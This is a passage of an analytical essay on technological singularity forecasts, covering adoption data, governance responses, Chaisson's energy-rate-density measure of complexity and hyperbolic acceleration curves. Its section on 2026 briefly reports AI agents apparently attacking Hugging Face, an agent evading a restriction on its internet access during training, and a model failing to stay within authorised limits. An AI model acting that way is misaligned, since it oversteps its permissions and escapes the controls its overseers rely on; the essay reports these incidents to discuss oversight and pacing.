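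These figures are strong evidence against an imminent economic upheaval, but they reveal little about how fast research moves inside a laboratory. The trading firm Citadel Securities argued in early 2026 that commentators confuse recursive technology with recursive adoption, as reported in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026). If technology can improve itself quickly without being adopted quickly, then slow adoption doesn't imply slow self-improvement.

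A laboratory is a single adopter, and an unusually well-placed one. Its staff understand the tools, own the computers and can change their working methods without asking a regulator. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how, within about three years, the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit entire files.

In the example from Chan and colleagues, software quality doubles nine times in seventeen months. If the share of American firms using AI kept rising at the pace in the Census figures, it would go from 22 to about 30 per cent in that time. Most of an intelligence explosion could therefore happen while about seven in ten firms still used no AI. The economy would show few signs of it beforehand, so adoption surveys would be a poor early warning.

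Slow adoption could still hold back the laboratories indirectly by depriving them of revenue and data from real use. Revenue has not been a severe constraint so far. Epoch AI notes that the major AI companies' combined annualised revenues grew more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. Shallow use by many customers can evidently pay for a lot of research. Data from real use may be the tighter constraint in fields such as medicine, where a model has to learn from events outside a computer.

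### A disagreement about history

If the same figures can fit both an explosion and a slow transition, the two sides may be disagreeing about something else. In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, who study politics at Georgetown University, suggest that the disagreement is about history. They call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, regard the transformation as inevitable, while weak ones, such as Bostrom, regard it as likely. Weak sceptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth. Strong sceptics think nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead.

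Anyone who takes a side has to decide, at least implicitly, whether intelligence can exist outside biology and whether we would recognise it, how far ahead anyone can forecast technology, and whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stall. Fisher and Severini answer the last question by comparing the pace of innovation with the growth of bottlenecks that hold it up. If bottlenecks multiply faster than people can overcome them, technology stagnates. If innovations and bottlenecks keep pace with each other, progress is steady. If innovations outpace bottlenecks, each innovation makes the next easier and the result is a singularity.

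Fisher and Severini's most useful criticism is of the evidence behind moderate forecasts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relied on surveys of experts rather than the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil. But about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' organisers, and only 31 per cent of those asked replied to the more recent survey. People who already took the singularity seriously were probably more likely to answer. Fisher and Severini suspect that the older doctrine re-entered the argument this way, presented as expert opinion.

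They examine the sceptics just as closely. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis, a long-standing critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-shaped curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at around 72 per cent. Use in the United States is now about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had presented his figure as notional, but the error shows that predicting a ceiling can be as wrong as predicting endless growth.

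Fisher and Severini go too far when they suggest that these questions may never have full answers. Nobody can predict the whole future of technology, but researchers can measure how much AI speeds up particular kinds of research and whether the gains are growing. They are also wrong that every transformationalist must assume technology will keep improving exponentially. Kurzweil's argument depends on that assumption, but Good's does not, since an intelligence explosion could begin after decades of slow progress.

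### What AI scenarios leave out

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues more specifically in his August 2026 paper that many scenarios describe how AI changes society but not how society responds. Ishizaki and Sugiyama's model of a singularity through self-improvement, for example, assumes "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Jedlička mainly criticizes two accounts in which people gradually lose control, one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and the other by Kulveit and colleagues. Both describe many feedback loops between AI and society, but in his reading every loop makes matters worse, and none involves people noticing the danger and acting against it.

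Jedlička lists several mechanisms that could redirect events. People act on their beliefs about a technology, accurate or not. Those who are harmed by a technology may organise against it, as English textile workers did when they smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812. He thinks resistance to AI could be more effective because it threatens skilled professionals, who are better placed to organise, and he cites the American screenwriters who demanded protection from it in 2023. People whose livelihoods depend on AI companies would have reason to organise in support of AI.

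Early decisions can also become hard to reverse. Britain settled the width of its railway tracks by an act of Parliament in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before the Civil War, and the Union's victory hastened the adoption of a single standard. Choices about training data or whether to publish a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) could have similarly lasting effects. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States because their institutions differ.

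Personal attachment could work in either direction. He cites an experiment in which children grew attached within days to robots that could not speak, and went to the robots for comfort while their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions might defend them politically. Others might resent a machine that watches them and tells them what to do.

These mechanisms are real, and a forecast that ignores them deserves less confidence, but the list does not show which of them will prevail. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting direct effect on the machines, and he describes his framework as an addition to the range of scenarios rather than a complete predictive model. The framework gives good reasons to doubt that change will be smooth, but it does not give good reasons to expect slower change.

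### The singularity as a story people act on

Jedlička distinguishes the technological singularity from what he calls the social singularity, a break in social life that occurs because people expect the technological one. They begin to act as though it were already close, and their actions become powerful enough to redirect the technology. If enough people believed the forecast and stopped the research, their belief could even make it false.

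It could also be self-fulfilling. Customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so make it fail, even if it was sound. Fisher and Severini see the same danger in the race to build human-level AI, since each company or government that thinks the technology is inevitable has a reason to build it first. If it does become inevitable, they write, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Dafoe treats competition as a cause of technology's direction; on this account, that competition results partly from beliefs about where technology is heading.

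Governments also act on the story. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement warning of extinction from AI, signed by Hinton and many other researchers. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, cited such warnings as a reason for international regulation. Fisher and Severini complain that he presented them as the uniform judgement of experts, when experts disagreed deeply.

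Companies have an interest in how such stories are told. The claim that a product will soon transform the world can attract investors and staff, and the claim that nobody can stop it makes regulation look futile. Alarm can be profitable too, and the investor Marc Andreessen accused some AI executives of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would keep out new competitors. An AI company could also promote doubt about superintelligence to delay regulation, as tobacco companies once did with doubt about the science of smoking.

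These motives are grounds for checking a company's claims, but they do not show that the claims are false. An engineer can sincerely believe a forecast that also raises the company's share price. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Congress that policy discussions often treat human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while the engineers working on it regard it as a serious goal.

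### The restraint of 2026

If institutions set the pace, they should be able to slow a technology down while competitors still want it. The events of 2026 provide a first test. In July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Several delays followed at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Company | What it delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
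| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in its riskier training environments | Several weeks, reported on 31 August |
| OpenAI | Other work in which its most capable models used software tools | From late September, with no date set for resuming |
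| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra was out in November |

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the results of its own attempts. OpenAI gave the August dates in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes its pause and a halt to outside tests of its models' hacking ability. The Press Trust of India reported that the September pause came after an agent evaded a restriction on its internet access during training. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

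The calls for a slower pace were more ambitious than the pauses. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors.

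By early December the promises had produced some results. Zvi reported in *AI #197*, a weekly commentary, that OpenAI was allowing at least some form of embedded evaluators. Amodei had published a second essay, listing five elements he wanted in legislation. OpenAI had released figures on its base models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and suggested that the figures could help people judge how fast the technology was advancing. All of this makes progress easier to observe, which any agreement to limit it would require, but it doesn't limit progress itself.

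The delays were real choices, and the companies gave something up to make them. They contradict the crudest determinism, in which nobody can even hesitate. But they were short. In the example from Chan and colleagues, the first doubling of software quality takes four and a half months, so a complete halt of two weeks would equal about a tenth of that time. OpenAI's two-week pause covered only one kind of training. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept one model from the public, but according to Zvi in *AI #195*, a successor had appeared by November, along with new models from Anthropic and Google. Zvi, who wants a slowdown, thought at the time that capabilities were still advancing "scary fast".

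The pauses also fit Dafoe's account better than they first appear to. Companies stopped when their own systems misbehaved, and a company that cannot control its product has commercial and legal reasons to stop, regardless of what its rivals do. The events also do not amount to a social singularity in Jedlička's sense. The pauses responded mainly to incidents that had already happened. Amodei's essays and the accord responded to what might happen next, but they had not yet forced anyone to redirect their research.

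Even Narayanan and Kapoor expect little from attempts to restrict the technology itself. The treaties against nuclear weapons worked as well as they did partly because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, they argue, and rival states can match the most advanced systems within months. Their view of competition is close to Dafoe's, but they draw a different conclusion from it, that governments should build up society's defences, and they count on slow deployment to allow time for this. An intelligence explosion inside a few laboratories would leave much less time, because most of the institutions they rely on act only when a technology reaches its users.

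A determinist would find it much harder to explain a long halt by one company while its rivals carried on, or a binding limit that all the companies obeyed. Neither is on record as of early December 2026.

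## Cosmic evolution: the singularity as one transition among many

Determinists and their critics both explain machines through the people who build, buy and regulate them. Big history covers a much longer period, starting with the Big Bang nearly fourteen billion years ago, and people appear very late in it. On that scale, a takeover by machines would follow many earlier changes in which more complex things arose from simpler ones.

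The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson tried to quantify this idea in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* (Chaisson, 2012). He divides history into physical evolution, which produced galaxies, stars and planets; biological evolution, which produced plants and animals; and cultural evolution, which produced societies and their tools. He calls any major milestone in this history a singularity, including the first stars, the origin of life, the first many-celled organisms and language. By this definition, the arrival of superhuman machines would be a singularity even if their progress then slowed down.

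### Measuring complexity by energy flow

Chaisson needed a measure of complexity that he could apply to a star, a lizard and a laptop. He rejected information content because he found it hard to define and harder to measure. Energy is easier to measure, but total energy would give the wrong ranking, since a star uses vastly more of it than an amoeba and is, he thinks, much simpler. He therefore uses energy rate density, the energy that flows through a system per second and per gram:

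*energy rate density = power ÷ mass*

The Sun gives out about 4 × 10³³ ergs per second and has a mass of about 2 × 10³³ grams, so its energy rate density is 2 erg/s/g. (An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, and 10,000 erg/s/g equals one watt per kilogram.) The Sun is bright because it is so large. A gram of human brain uses energy about 75,000 times as fast as a gram of the Sun releases it.

Chaisson calculates the value for human society by dividing the world's energy use by the total mass of its people. About seven billion people used roughly 18 terawatts, or 1.8 × 10²⁰ ergs per second. If they weighed 50 kilograms on average, which allows for children, their total mass was 3.5 × 10¹⁴ grams, and the result is about 5 × 10⁵ erg/s/g.

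| System | erg/s/g | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Sun | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Most recently evolved plants | 10,000 | 1 |
| Human body | 20,000 | 2 |
| Human brain | 150,000 | 15 |
| Laptop | 280,000 | 28 |
| World society | 500,000 | 50 |
| Car | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Society in the most developed countries | 2,000,000 | 200 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 27,000,000 | 2,700 |
| F-35 fighter jet | 82,000,000 | 8,200 |

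The values also rise within most groups. Values for plants rose nearly tenfold over a few hundred million years. Hunter-gatherers some 300,000 years ago used about 3 × 10⁴ erg/s/g, and farmers ten thousand years ago used about 10⁵. Early steam engines reached about 10⁴, Daimler's 1899 petrol engine 2.2 × 10⁵, and the Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft engine 10⁶.

### A milestone but no culmination

Chaisson concludes from the figures for societies and machines that both are rising, machines faster, though growth in each may be slowing. He also concludes that their combined curve rises faster than an exponential, and that "a technological singularity, viewed as an evolutionary milestone, is indeed near". He adds that it is "neither more nor less significant" than many earlier ones.

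He denies that human beings are the goal or high point of the process. He draws cosmic history as an arrow, but says it points only to the future in general. He expects new forms of complexity to eventually overtake us, as people overtook plants and reptiles, and considers this normal, though it may hurt our egos. He admits he cannot prove that cosmic evolution has no purpose, and calls his statements on the subject "hardly more than squishy opinions".

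Chaisson's claim about significance is also an opinion. By his own figures, the present transition is by far the fastest. Energy flow per gram in machines rose from 10⁴ to more than 8 × 10⁷ erg/s/g within about three centuries, an increase of several thousandfold, while in plants it took a few hundred million years to rise nearly tenfold. Chaisson could reply that the latest stage of an accelerating curve is always the fastest so far, so speed alone doesn't make ours special. That is a good reply to anyone who infers a unique event from the curve, but it doesn't show that the transitions are equally important, because energy flow doesn't measure importance.

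Chaisson says the data are too imprecise to settle whether people will merge with machines, lose control to them or coexist with them. He thinks coexistence is possible, noting that galaxies did not disappear when stars formed in them and that plants and animals adapted to each other's benefit. These precedents are selective. He also writes that evolution has "few winners and mostly losers", and most of the complex systems that ever existed are gone. A closer precedent for the arrival of a more intelligent rival is the spread of *Homo sapiens*, which outcompeted the other human species.

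Chaisson is less cautious about whether people should stop the growth of machines. He writes that, given the natural rise of his curves, "we should not and could not". But the curves show only that societies have kept using more energy, which does not prove that they had no choice and cannot settle what they ought to choose.

### What the curves can support

The claim of faster-than-exponential growth depends on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. Chaisson says that its straight lines represent exponential growth, but this is a mistake. An exponential is straight when only the vertical scale is logarithmic. When both scales are, a straight line is a power law. If *t* is the number of years before the present, and *C* and *k* are constants, the formula is

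*energy rate density = C ÷ tᵏ*

This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity when *t* is zero, which is always the date from which the years are counted. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (Chaisson, 2014), a later paper, gives slightly revised values of 4 × 10⁴ for hunter-gatherers and 3 × 10⁵ for the industrialists of two hundred years ago. With these values *k* is about 0.28, so energy rate density nearly doubles whenever the number of years before the present falls by a factor of ten. Somebody in 1800 could have put the same early societies on nearly the same line and found that it reached infinity in 1800. The straight line is therefore no evidence that our time is a turning point.

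Chaisson's combined curve has a separate problem, because energy rate densities do not add. If 10 watts flow through one kilogram and 100 watts through another, the pair has 55 watts per kilogram, not 110. Even if they did add, the combined curve would rise faster than an exponential simply because any sum of two exponentials with different growth rates does. Suppose that the value for societies doubles every hundred years and the value for machines every twenty. The doubling time of the sum falls from nearly a hundred years towards twenty, but never below it. The sum's growth rate rises even though each part's is constant, and the sum has a finite value at every date.

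Chaisson himself expects growth to level off. He observes that the energy rate density of many systems rises steeply for a time and then flattens, tracing an S-shaped curve, and he thinks the long cosmic curve is probably the sum of many such curves. By 2014 he thought engines and aircraft, and perhaps society as a whole, were already starting to level off.

In the same paper he calculates a physical limit on growth in energy use. Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Energy from coal, oil or nuclear reactors adds to the heat that the earth receives from the Sun, even without greenhouse gas emissions. Chaisson estimates that extra heat equal to 4 per cent of the solar energy the earth absorbs, or about 4,800 terawatts, would warm the surface by 3 °C. Energy use would grow from 19 terawatts to that level in about eight doublings, or 280 years at 2 per cent a year. Sunlight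 collected on the ground adds no heat, so he recommends solar power rather than lower energy use. The limit is too distant to affect a forecast about AI in the next few decades.

The forecaster Theodore Modis went further in a commentary printed with the 2012 chapter, arguing that the S-curves for societies and machines have shorter and shorter lives, as happens when a larger S-curve approaches its ceiling. He concluded that complexity would soon grow more slowly, and regretted that Chaisson would not offer even an educated guess about the future. The evidence for a ceiling is weak, because stages also get shorter when growth is accelerating and no ceiling is near. Modis also once set the ceiling for internet use too low, which is another reason for caution.

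### Does energy flow measure complexity?

Chaisson measures complexity by energy rate density, which makes an F-35 about 550 times as complex as a human brain. Many people will take this as a refutation, and simpler machines make the problem worse. An electric kettle that draws three kilowatts and weighs two kilograms when full has an energy rate density of 1.5 × 10⁷ erg/s/g, a hundred times that of the brain.

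Chaisson replies that he has "no qualms" about machines that rank above brains, since people built them and could have made something that functions in a more complex way than they do. He notes that birds and flying insects also rank high among animals, and suggests that moving in three dimensions is an especially complex task. He accepts that there will be exceptions and cares more about the overall trend than about single values. He says other measures may work better for one kind of system, but he knows of no other that covers all of them.

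The point about flight is unconvincing, because a flyer needs a lot of power to hold itself up whether its controls are simple or elaborate. The appeal to exceptions is reasonable only if we have some other way to tell how complex a kettle is. Without one, Chaisson can call any awkward result an exception, and no result could count against the measure. His last reply is the best, because a single quantity that anybody can calculate for a galaxy and a city is useful, and this one does rise broadly in the order in which these systems appeared. But the fact that it can be calculated for everything does not make it a measure of complexity.

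Modis thought energy rate density was the best attempt to quantify complexity he had seen, but he objected that nobody would accept that riding a bicycle is ten times as complex as playing the violin. Chaisson's figures, about 2 × 10⁵ erg/s/g for cycling and 5 × 10⁴ for the violin, differ by a factor of four, not ten. The objection still holds, since cycling uses more energy mainly because it is harder physical work.

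The rankings also depend on what Chaisson counts. For society, he includes the energy that flows through cars, factories and buildings but leaves out their mass, because he wants to measure the flow through the human network. If each person's share of this equipment weighed only one tonne, including it would lower the value for world society from 5 × 10⁵ to about 2.5 × 10⁴ erg/s/g, close to that of a human body. He calculates the car's value for the hours when it is running, which he assumes to be six a day. Averaged over the whole day, as the figure for society is, it falls to about 3 × 10⁵. For fighter jets, he uses the rated power of the engines, though a jet is parked much of the time.

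Energy rate density works especially badly for computers, the technology that matters most for the singularity. Chaisson gives 6.4 × 10⁴ erg/s/g for ENIAC, the room-sized computer of the 1940s, and 3.2 × 10⁵ for the Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s. A desktop computer from 1990 has 2 × 10⁵, and a later MacBook 2.8 × 10⁵. The laptop ranks slightly below the Cray, although the number of transistors on a chip rose about a hundred-thousandfold over roughly the same decades. These figures do not support Chaisson's suggestion that rising energy rate density may underlie Moore's law. Engineers have improved computers largely by getting more calculation out of each unit of energy, which energy rate density does not measure. Halving a laptop's power consumption without changing its weight or speed would halve its energy rate density.

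Energy rate density does not measure what software accomplishes. Two identical laptops have the same energy rate density if one is proving theorems and the other is running an equally demanding program that does nothing useful. In the software explosion that Chan and colleagues describe, a company could double the quality of its software nine times on the same chips without changing their energy rate density. Chaisson's data can therefore neither support nor rule out such an explosion.

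He does not claim that his figures for energy flow per gram measure intelligence. He says that a laptop is not cleverer than a person just because more energy flows through each gram of it. His figures for animals support this, since even a mouse's brain has about 10⁵ erg/s/g, two thirds of the value for a human brain.

### Machines as the usual outcome

Chaisson thinks evolution is unpredictable and does not forecast what will follow humanity, but Steven Dick, an astronomer and former chief historian of NASA, does. Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, argues that if intelligent life is common and long-lived, most of it has probably become artificial already. He calls this a postbiological universe.

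Dick notes that the first rocky planets around Sun-like stars could have formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence took five billion years to evolve on them, roughly as long as it took on Earth, the oldest civilisations could be 7.5 billion years old. He then assumes that culture changes much faster than biology and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". He calls this the Intelligence Principle, and supports it by arguing that a society endangers itself if it declines to improve its intelligence. This is close to Dafoe's argument from competition, applied to every inhabited planet.

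According to Dick, a technological civilisation stays biological for less than about a century, may pass through a mixed stage of people and machines, and is almost certainly postbiological after a thousand years. If civilisations typically last a billion years and are biological for a thousand of them, only one in a million is biological at any time. This fraction depends almost entirely on the assumed lifespan, and rises to one in ten if civilisations typically last ten thousand years.

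Dick acknowledges that he assumes machines can equal human intelligence, and that nobody has a reliable theory of how cultures evolve, even on Earth. His forecast of machine succession relies heavily on Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, so it does not independently confirm their claims. The forecast would also be hard to test, because he expects machine civilisations to be more interested in receiving signals than in sending them. Astronomers could search for a long time, hear nothing and learn little about whether he is right.

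Dick's timetable is much slower than Good's. A handover that takes up to a thousand years requires only steady improvement and a reason to continue, not an explosion. Dick also doesn't treat machine intelligence as the culmination of history, since he expects it to evolve into something else. But his principle gives cultural evolution a direction, towards greater intelligence, while Chaisson sees no progress towards anything.

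Dick's account also suggests why this transition might matter more than Chaisson allows. Dick writes that a machine could pass on everything it knows to its successor. David Christian, the historian who introduced the term "big history", thinks a weaker version of this ability makes people exceptional. He calls it collective learning in his chapter of *Cosmos and Culture*, edited by Dick and Lupisella (2009). He argues that other apes are not much less intelligent than we are, but each has to learn almost everything afresh, whereas people use language to share and store what they learn. Chaisson holds that complex systems differ only in degree. If Christian is right, collective learning was a difference in kind, and machines that shared all their knowledge would take it much further. Christian also describes Chaisson's claims about energy flow as "somewhat controversial".

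Cadell Last, another writer on big history, adds the possible birth of technological life to the physical, biological and cultural eras in *Big Historical Foundations for Deep Future Speculations* (Last, 2015). He calls this event atechnogenesis, echoing abiogenesis, the origin of life from lifeless matter. He considers two distant futures for the resulting civilisation: expansion through space, which should eventually make it visible from outside, and compression into ever denser machinery, in which case such civilisations could be common and still escape notice.

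The start of this transition is less clear. P2P Foundation's *Atechnogenesis*, a short wiki entry, defines it as the passage from a world without technology to one with it, and dates its start to the first members of the genus *Homo*. On that definition, the transition has already lasted more than two million years, and a sudden singularity would be at most its final stage.

Last also disagrees with Dick about who would make up the successor. Dick expects machines to replace biological minds, whereas *Global Brain* (Last, 2020) describes a superintelligence that emerges from the connections between people and their communication technology. The difference would be easy to observe in principle, because disconnecting all the people would cripple Last's superintelligence but barely affect Dick's.

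## Curves of acceleration drawn through all of history

Chaisson needed an energy figure for every system on his chart, but other writers chart the same long history with dates alone. They list turning points from the first stars or the origin of life to the internet, measure the time between them, and find that the gaps grow shorter. Such lists support what Eden, Moor and colleagues, in *Singularity Hypotheses*, call the argument from acceleration: technological progress has been accelerating for a long time, and there are good reasons to think it will keep accelerating for at least several more decades. Most people who have drawn the curves accept that progress has accelerated, but they disagree completely about whether it will continue to, sometimes while using the same list.

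### Kurzweil's law and the countdown chart

The idea is older than the word "singularity". Fisher and Severini trace it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the rate at which coal output doubled. Adams later applied his law to thought, and by 1909 he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Kurzweil calls his version the law of accelerating returns. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve and levels off. But engineers then move on to a successor, as they moved from vacuum tubes to transistors, and the successor starts a steeper curve. Kurzweil argues that the series of S-curves therefore traces an exponential. He applies the law to all of history, from the Big Bang through the first chemical structures, life, brains and tools. He also extends it forward to the mid-2040s, when he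 expects human and machine intelligence to merge, an outcome he calls our "destiny".

His main evidence is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Each point is an event, with the horizontal axis showing how long ago it happened and the vertical axis showing how many years passed before the next one. Life began about four billion years ago, and the next event came two billion years later. The Industrial Revolution began 225 years before 2000, and the next event came only 125 years later. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the points fall close to a straight line.

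One version of the chart uses a list compiled by Modis, who strongly objects to what Kurzweil made of it. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that he collected fifteen timelines, including Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" and one from a Nobel laureate in biochemistry, and found 302 events in them. The events formed clusters, and he turned each cluster into one "canonical" milestone with an average date, which gave him 28 milestones. He acknowledged that only twelve of the timelines were independent, that one consisted of his own guesses, and that one source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for his class. Averaging also shifted some dates, so the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs is dated about ten million years too late.

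### The population equation of 1960

Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had published a curve based on counting people rather than choosing events. They fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population from the year 1 to 1958, found that it reached infinity in late 2026, and called their paper in *Science* "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow scholar who builds mathematical models of history, gives a rounded form of their equation. According to Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, it is

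*population in millions = 215,000 ÷ (2027 − year)*

The curve gives 1.7 billion people for 1900 and 3.8 billion for 1970, both close to the real numbers. On such a curve, the percentage growth rate doubles when the population doubles. The economist Michael Kremer suggested that this happens because a larger population contains more potential inventors, whose inventions allow the world to support more people. This is a feedback loop like Good's, but with people in place of machines.

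The loop stopped working long before the date in the title. Korotayev thinks population began to leave the hyperbola in the early 1970s, while *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* puts the change in the mid-1960s. The formula gives 31 billion people for 2020, about four times the real number. Modis attributes the change to rising living standards, which gave people things they preferred to having more children. Korotayev argues that von Foerster's group never expected an infinite population, and that the date meant a centuries-old pattern was about to end.

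### From milestones to a formula

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a list of his own, with twenty "biospheric revolutions" from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. In 2003 he plotted the number of revolutions per year instead of the gap between them, so that a gap of a hundred years became a rate of 0.01 a year. Plotted in this way, the milestones rise as the population did. Korotayev then fitted both lists with the same kind of equation:

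*rate* = *C* ÷ (*t*\* − *t*)

Here *t* is the year, *t*\* is the year in which the rate becomes infinite, and *C* is a constant. The best fit to the list that Kurzweil took from Modis has a *C* of 2.054 and a *t*\* of 2029. For Panov's list, *C* is 1.886 and *t*\* is 2027. Both fits have an R², the usual measure of fit, of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect.

With *C* rounded to 2, the formula gives a rate of 2 ÷ 200, or one milestone a century, for 1829, two hundred years before the end date. It gives one every thousand years for the year 29 and one every million years for two million years ago. The gap after any milestone is therefore about half the time left until 2029. The table uses the exact value of *C* to compare this rule with the later part of Modis's list.

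| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Years given by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| Writing, the wheel, first empires | 4,907 | 2,470 | 2,403 |
| Greek city states, Buddha | 2,437 | 997 | 1,201 |
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 1,440 | 901 | 715 |
| Printing press, scientific method | 539 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial Revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
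| Modern physics, electricity, cars | 100 | 50 | 63 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | – | 17 |

If the pattern had continued, milestones as important as the internet would have followed in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and 2026, with infinitely many more before 2029.

Kurzweil calls this pattern exponential. Korotayev replies that an exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date, and that Kurzweil printed a hyperbola in his book without recognising it. The two are easy to confuse. Modis also fitted an exponential to his list, in which each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the last. Because the milestones also arrive faster and faster, progress that is exponential when counted by milestones is hyperbolic when counted by years, and the series ends around 2022.

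Some of Kurzweil's critics make the same mistake. Bess, in *Appendix L*, an online supplement to one of his books, tries to show that exponential progress leads to absurdity. He supposes that the achievements of the whole twentieth century would take twenty years to repeat at the pace of 2000, and that later repetitions take 14 years, 7, 3.5 and so on. After fifteen steps, or about 28 years, a repetition takes roughly eight hours. But this series is hyperbolic, not exponential. If the rate of progress simply doubles every ten years, successive portions equal to twenty years of progress at the starting rate take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These intervals shrink more and more slowly, and their total length has no limit.

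### One list and three forecasts

Kurzweil expects the acceleration to continue until machines transform human life. He grants that his exponential will eventually bend into an S-curve, but thinks this will happen too long after the singularity to matter. He did not get his date for the singularity, 2045, from the chart. According to Korotayev, Kurzweil never calculated where the curve ends.

Korotayev, who calculated an end date of 2027, reads it as a sign that the pattern must break at about that time, as population growth did, and that change will then slow for a long period. He thinks the slowdown began some decades before 2027. His evidence is the change in population growth around 1973, a similar change in world economic output, and several studies that find technological and scientific progress slowing. None of this evidence comes from the milestones, which show little sign of a slowdown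 under his fit. The gap from the transistor to the internet was only about seven years longer than his formula gives.

Modis also expects a slowdown, and he tries to derive it from the list of milestones. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it introduces multiplied by the time until the next one. If all the milestones are equally important, the change each one brings is inversely proportional to the gap that follows, so a gap of 50 years means twice as much change as a gap of 100. He then fits two curves to these values, an exponential and the bell-shaped curve of a logistic process's growth rate. The curves are almost identical until the top of the bell, but they lead to very different forecasts.

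| Milestone after the internet | Exponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 |

The bell curve peaks in the mid-1990s. On this account, people born in the 1940s will see more change than anyone before or after them, with as many as three milestones in one lifetime, and this century will bring only two more. Because the curve is symmetrical, Modis also infers that the universe will end in roughly fifteen billion years. That is a good reason to distrust the method, because he is deriving the fate of the universe from the dates of events on one planet.

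Modis admits that the logistic curve fits only slightly better than the exponential, and calls this a weak argument. He relies more on whether later milestones arrived when the exponential predicted. In 2012, he could find no obvious candidate for the one due in 2009. About ten years later, he reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that those due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not appeared either. That counts against the exponential, but Modis, who made the rival forecast, decided what qualified as a milestone. A supporter of Kurzweil might count the 2012 breakthrough in neural networks as one.

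Modis also argues that every natural growth process that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve. When the S-curve reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 per cent higher, a gap anyone can see, and about sevenfold growth remains. He thinks a process that has completed less than a tenth of its growth cannot yet have had a serious effect on society, so one that is already transforming the world should have little more than tenfold growth left. In his three examples (American oil production, transistors per chip and world population), the curve seemed to take off at between 7 and 13 per cent of the ceiling.

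But he had to estimate the ceilings for chips and population himself, and he and Kurzweil both accept that a new S-curve can begin where an old one ends. They disagree about whether a larger S-curve encloses the whole series, and how far away its ceiling is. Data from the rising part of a curve are very poor evidence on either question.

In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis used fourteen milestones in human evolution since the domestication of fire, counted AI as the latest, and judged it about as important as the internet. He expects the next milestone around 2050 to 2052. If the AI milestone is dated to ChatGPT's release in 2022, it came 27 years after the internet milestone of 1995. That gap is almost midway between the 17 years predicted from the hyperbola and the 38 predicted from the logistic curve. It is also shorter than the previous gap of 45 years,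 so on Modis's list the acceleration had not yet stopped.

Modis has also moved his turning point, from the mid-1990s in his 2012 estimate to "around our times" in 2025. Modis (2026) suggests that the rise in novelty "may soon begin slowing". He may be right this time, but an estimate that stays close to its publication date suggests that the data cannot show when the turning point occurs.

### How much a close fit proves

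The geophysicist Sergey Tsirel criticized the fits themselves in a Russian paper, *Big History and Singularity as Metaphors, Hypotheses and Forecast* (Tsirel, 2020). He showed that any list of events whose gaps shrink by a constant factor follows a hyperbola. Suppose each gap is half as long as the last, such as 100 years, then 50, then 25. The time left before the gaps shrink to zero is 200 years, then 100, then 50. The rate, at one event per gap, is therefore always 2 divided by the time left, which is Korotayev's formula. If each gap is a third as long as the last, only the constant changes, from 2 to 1.5.

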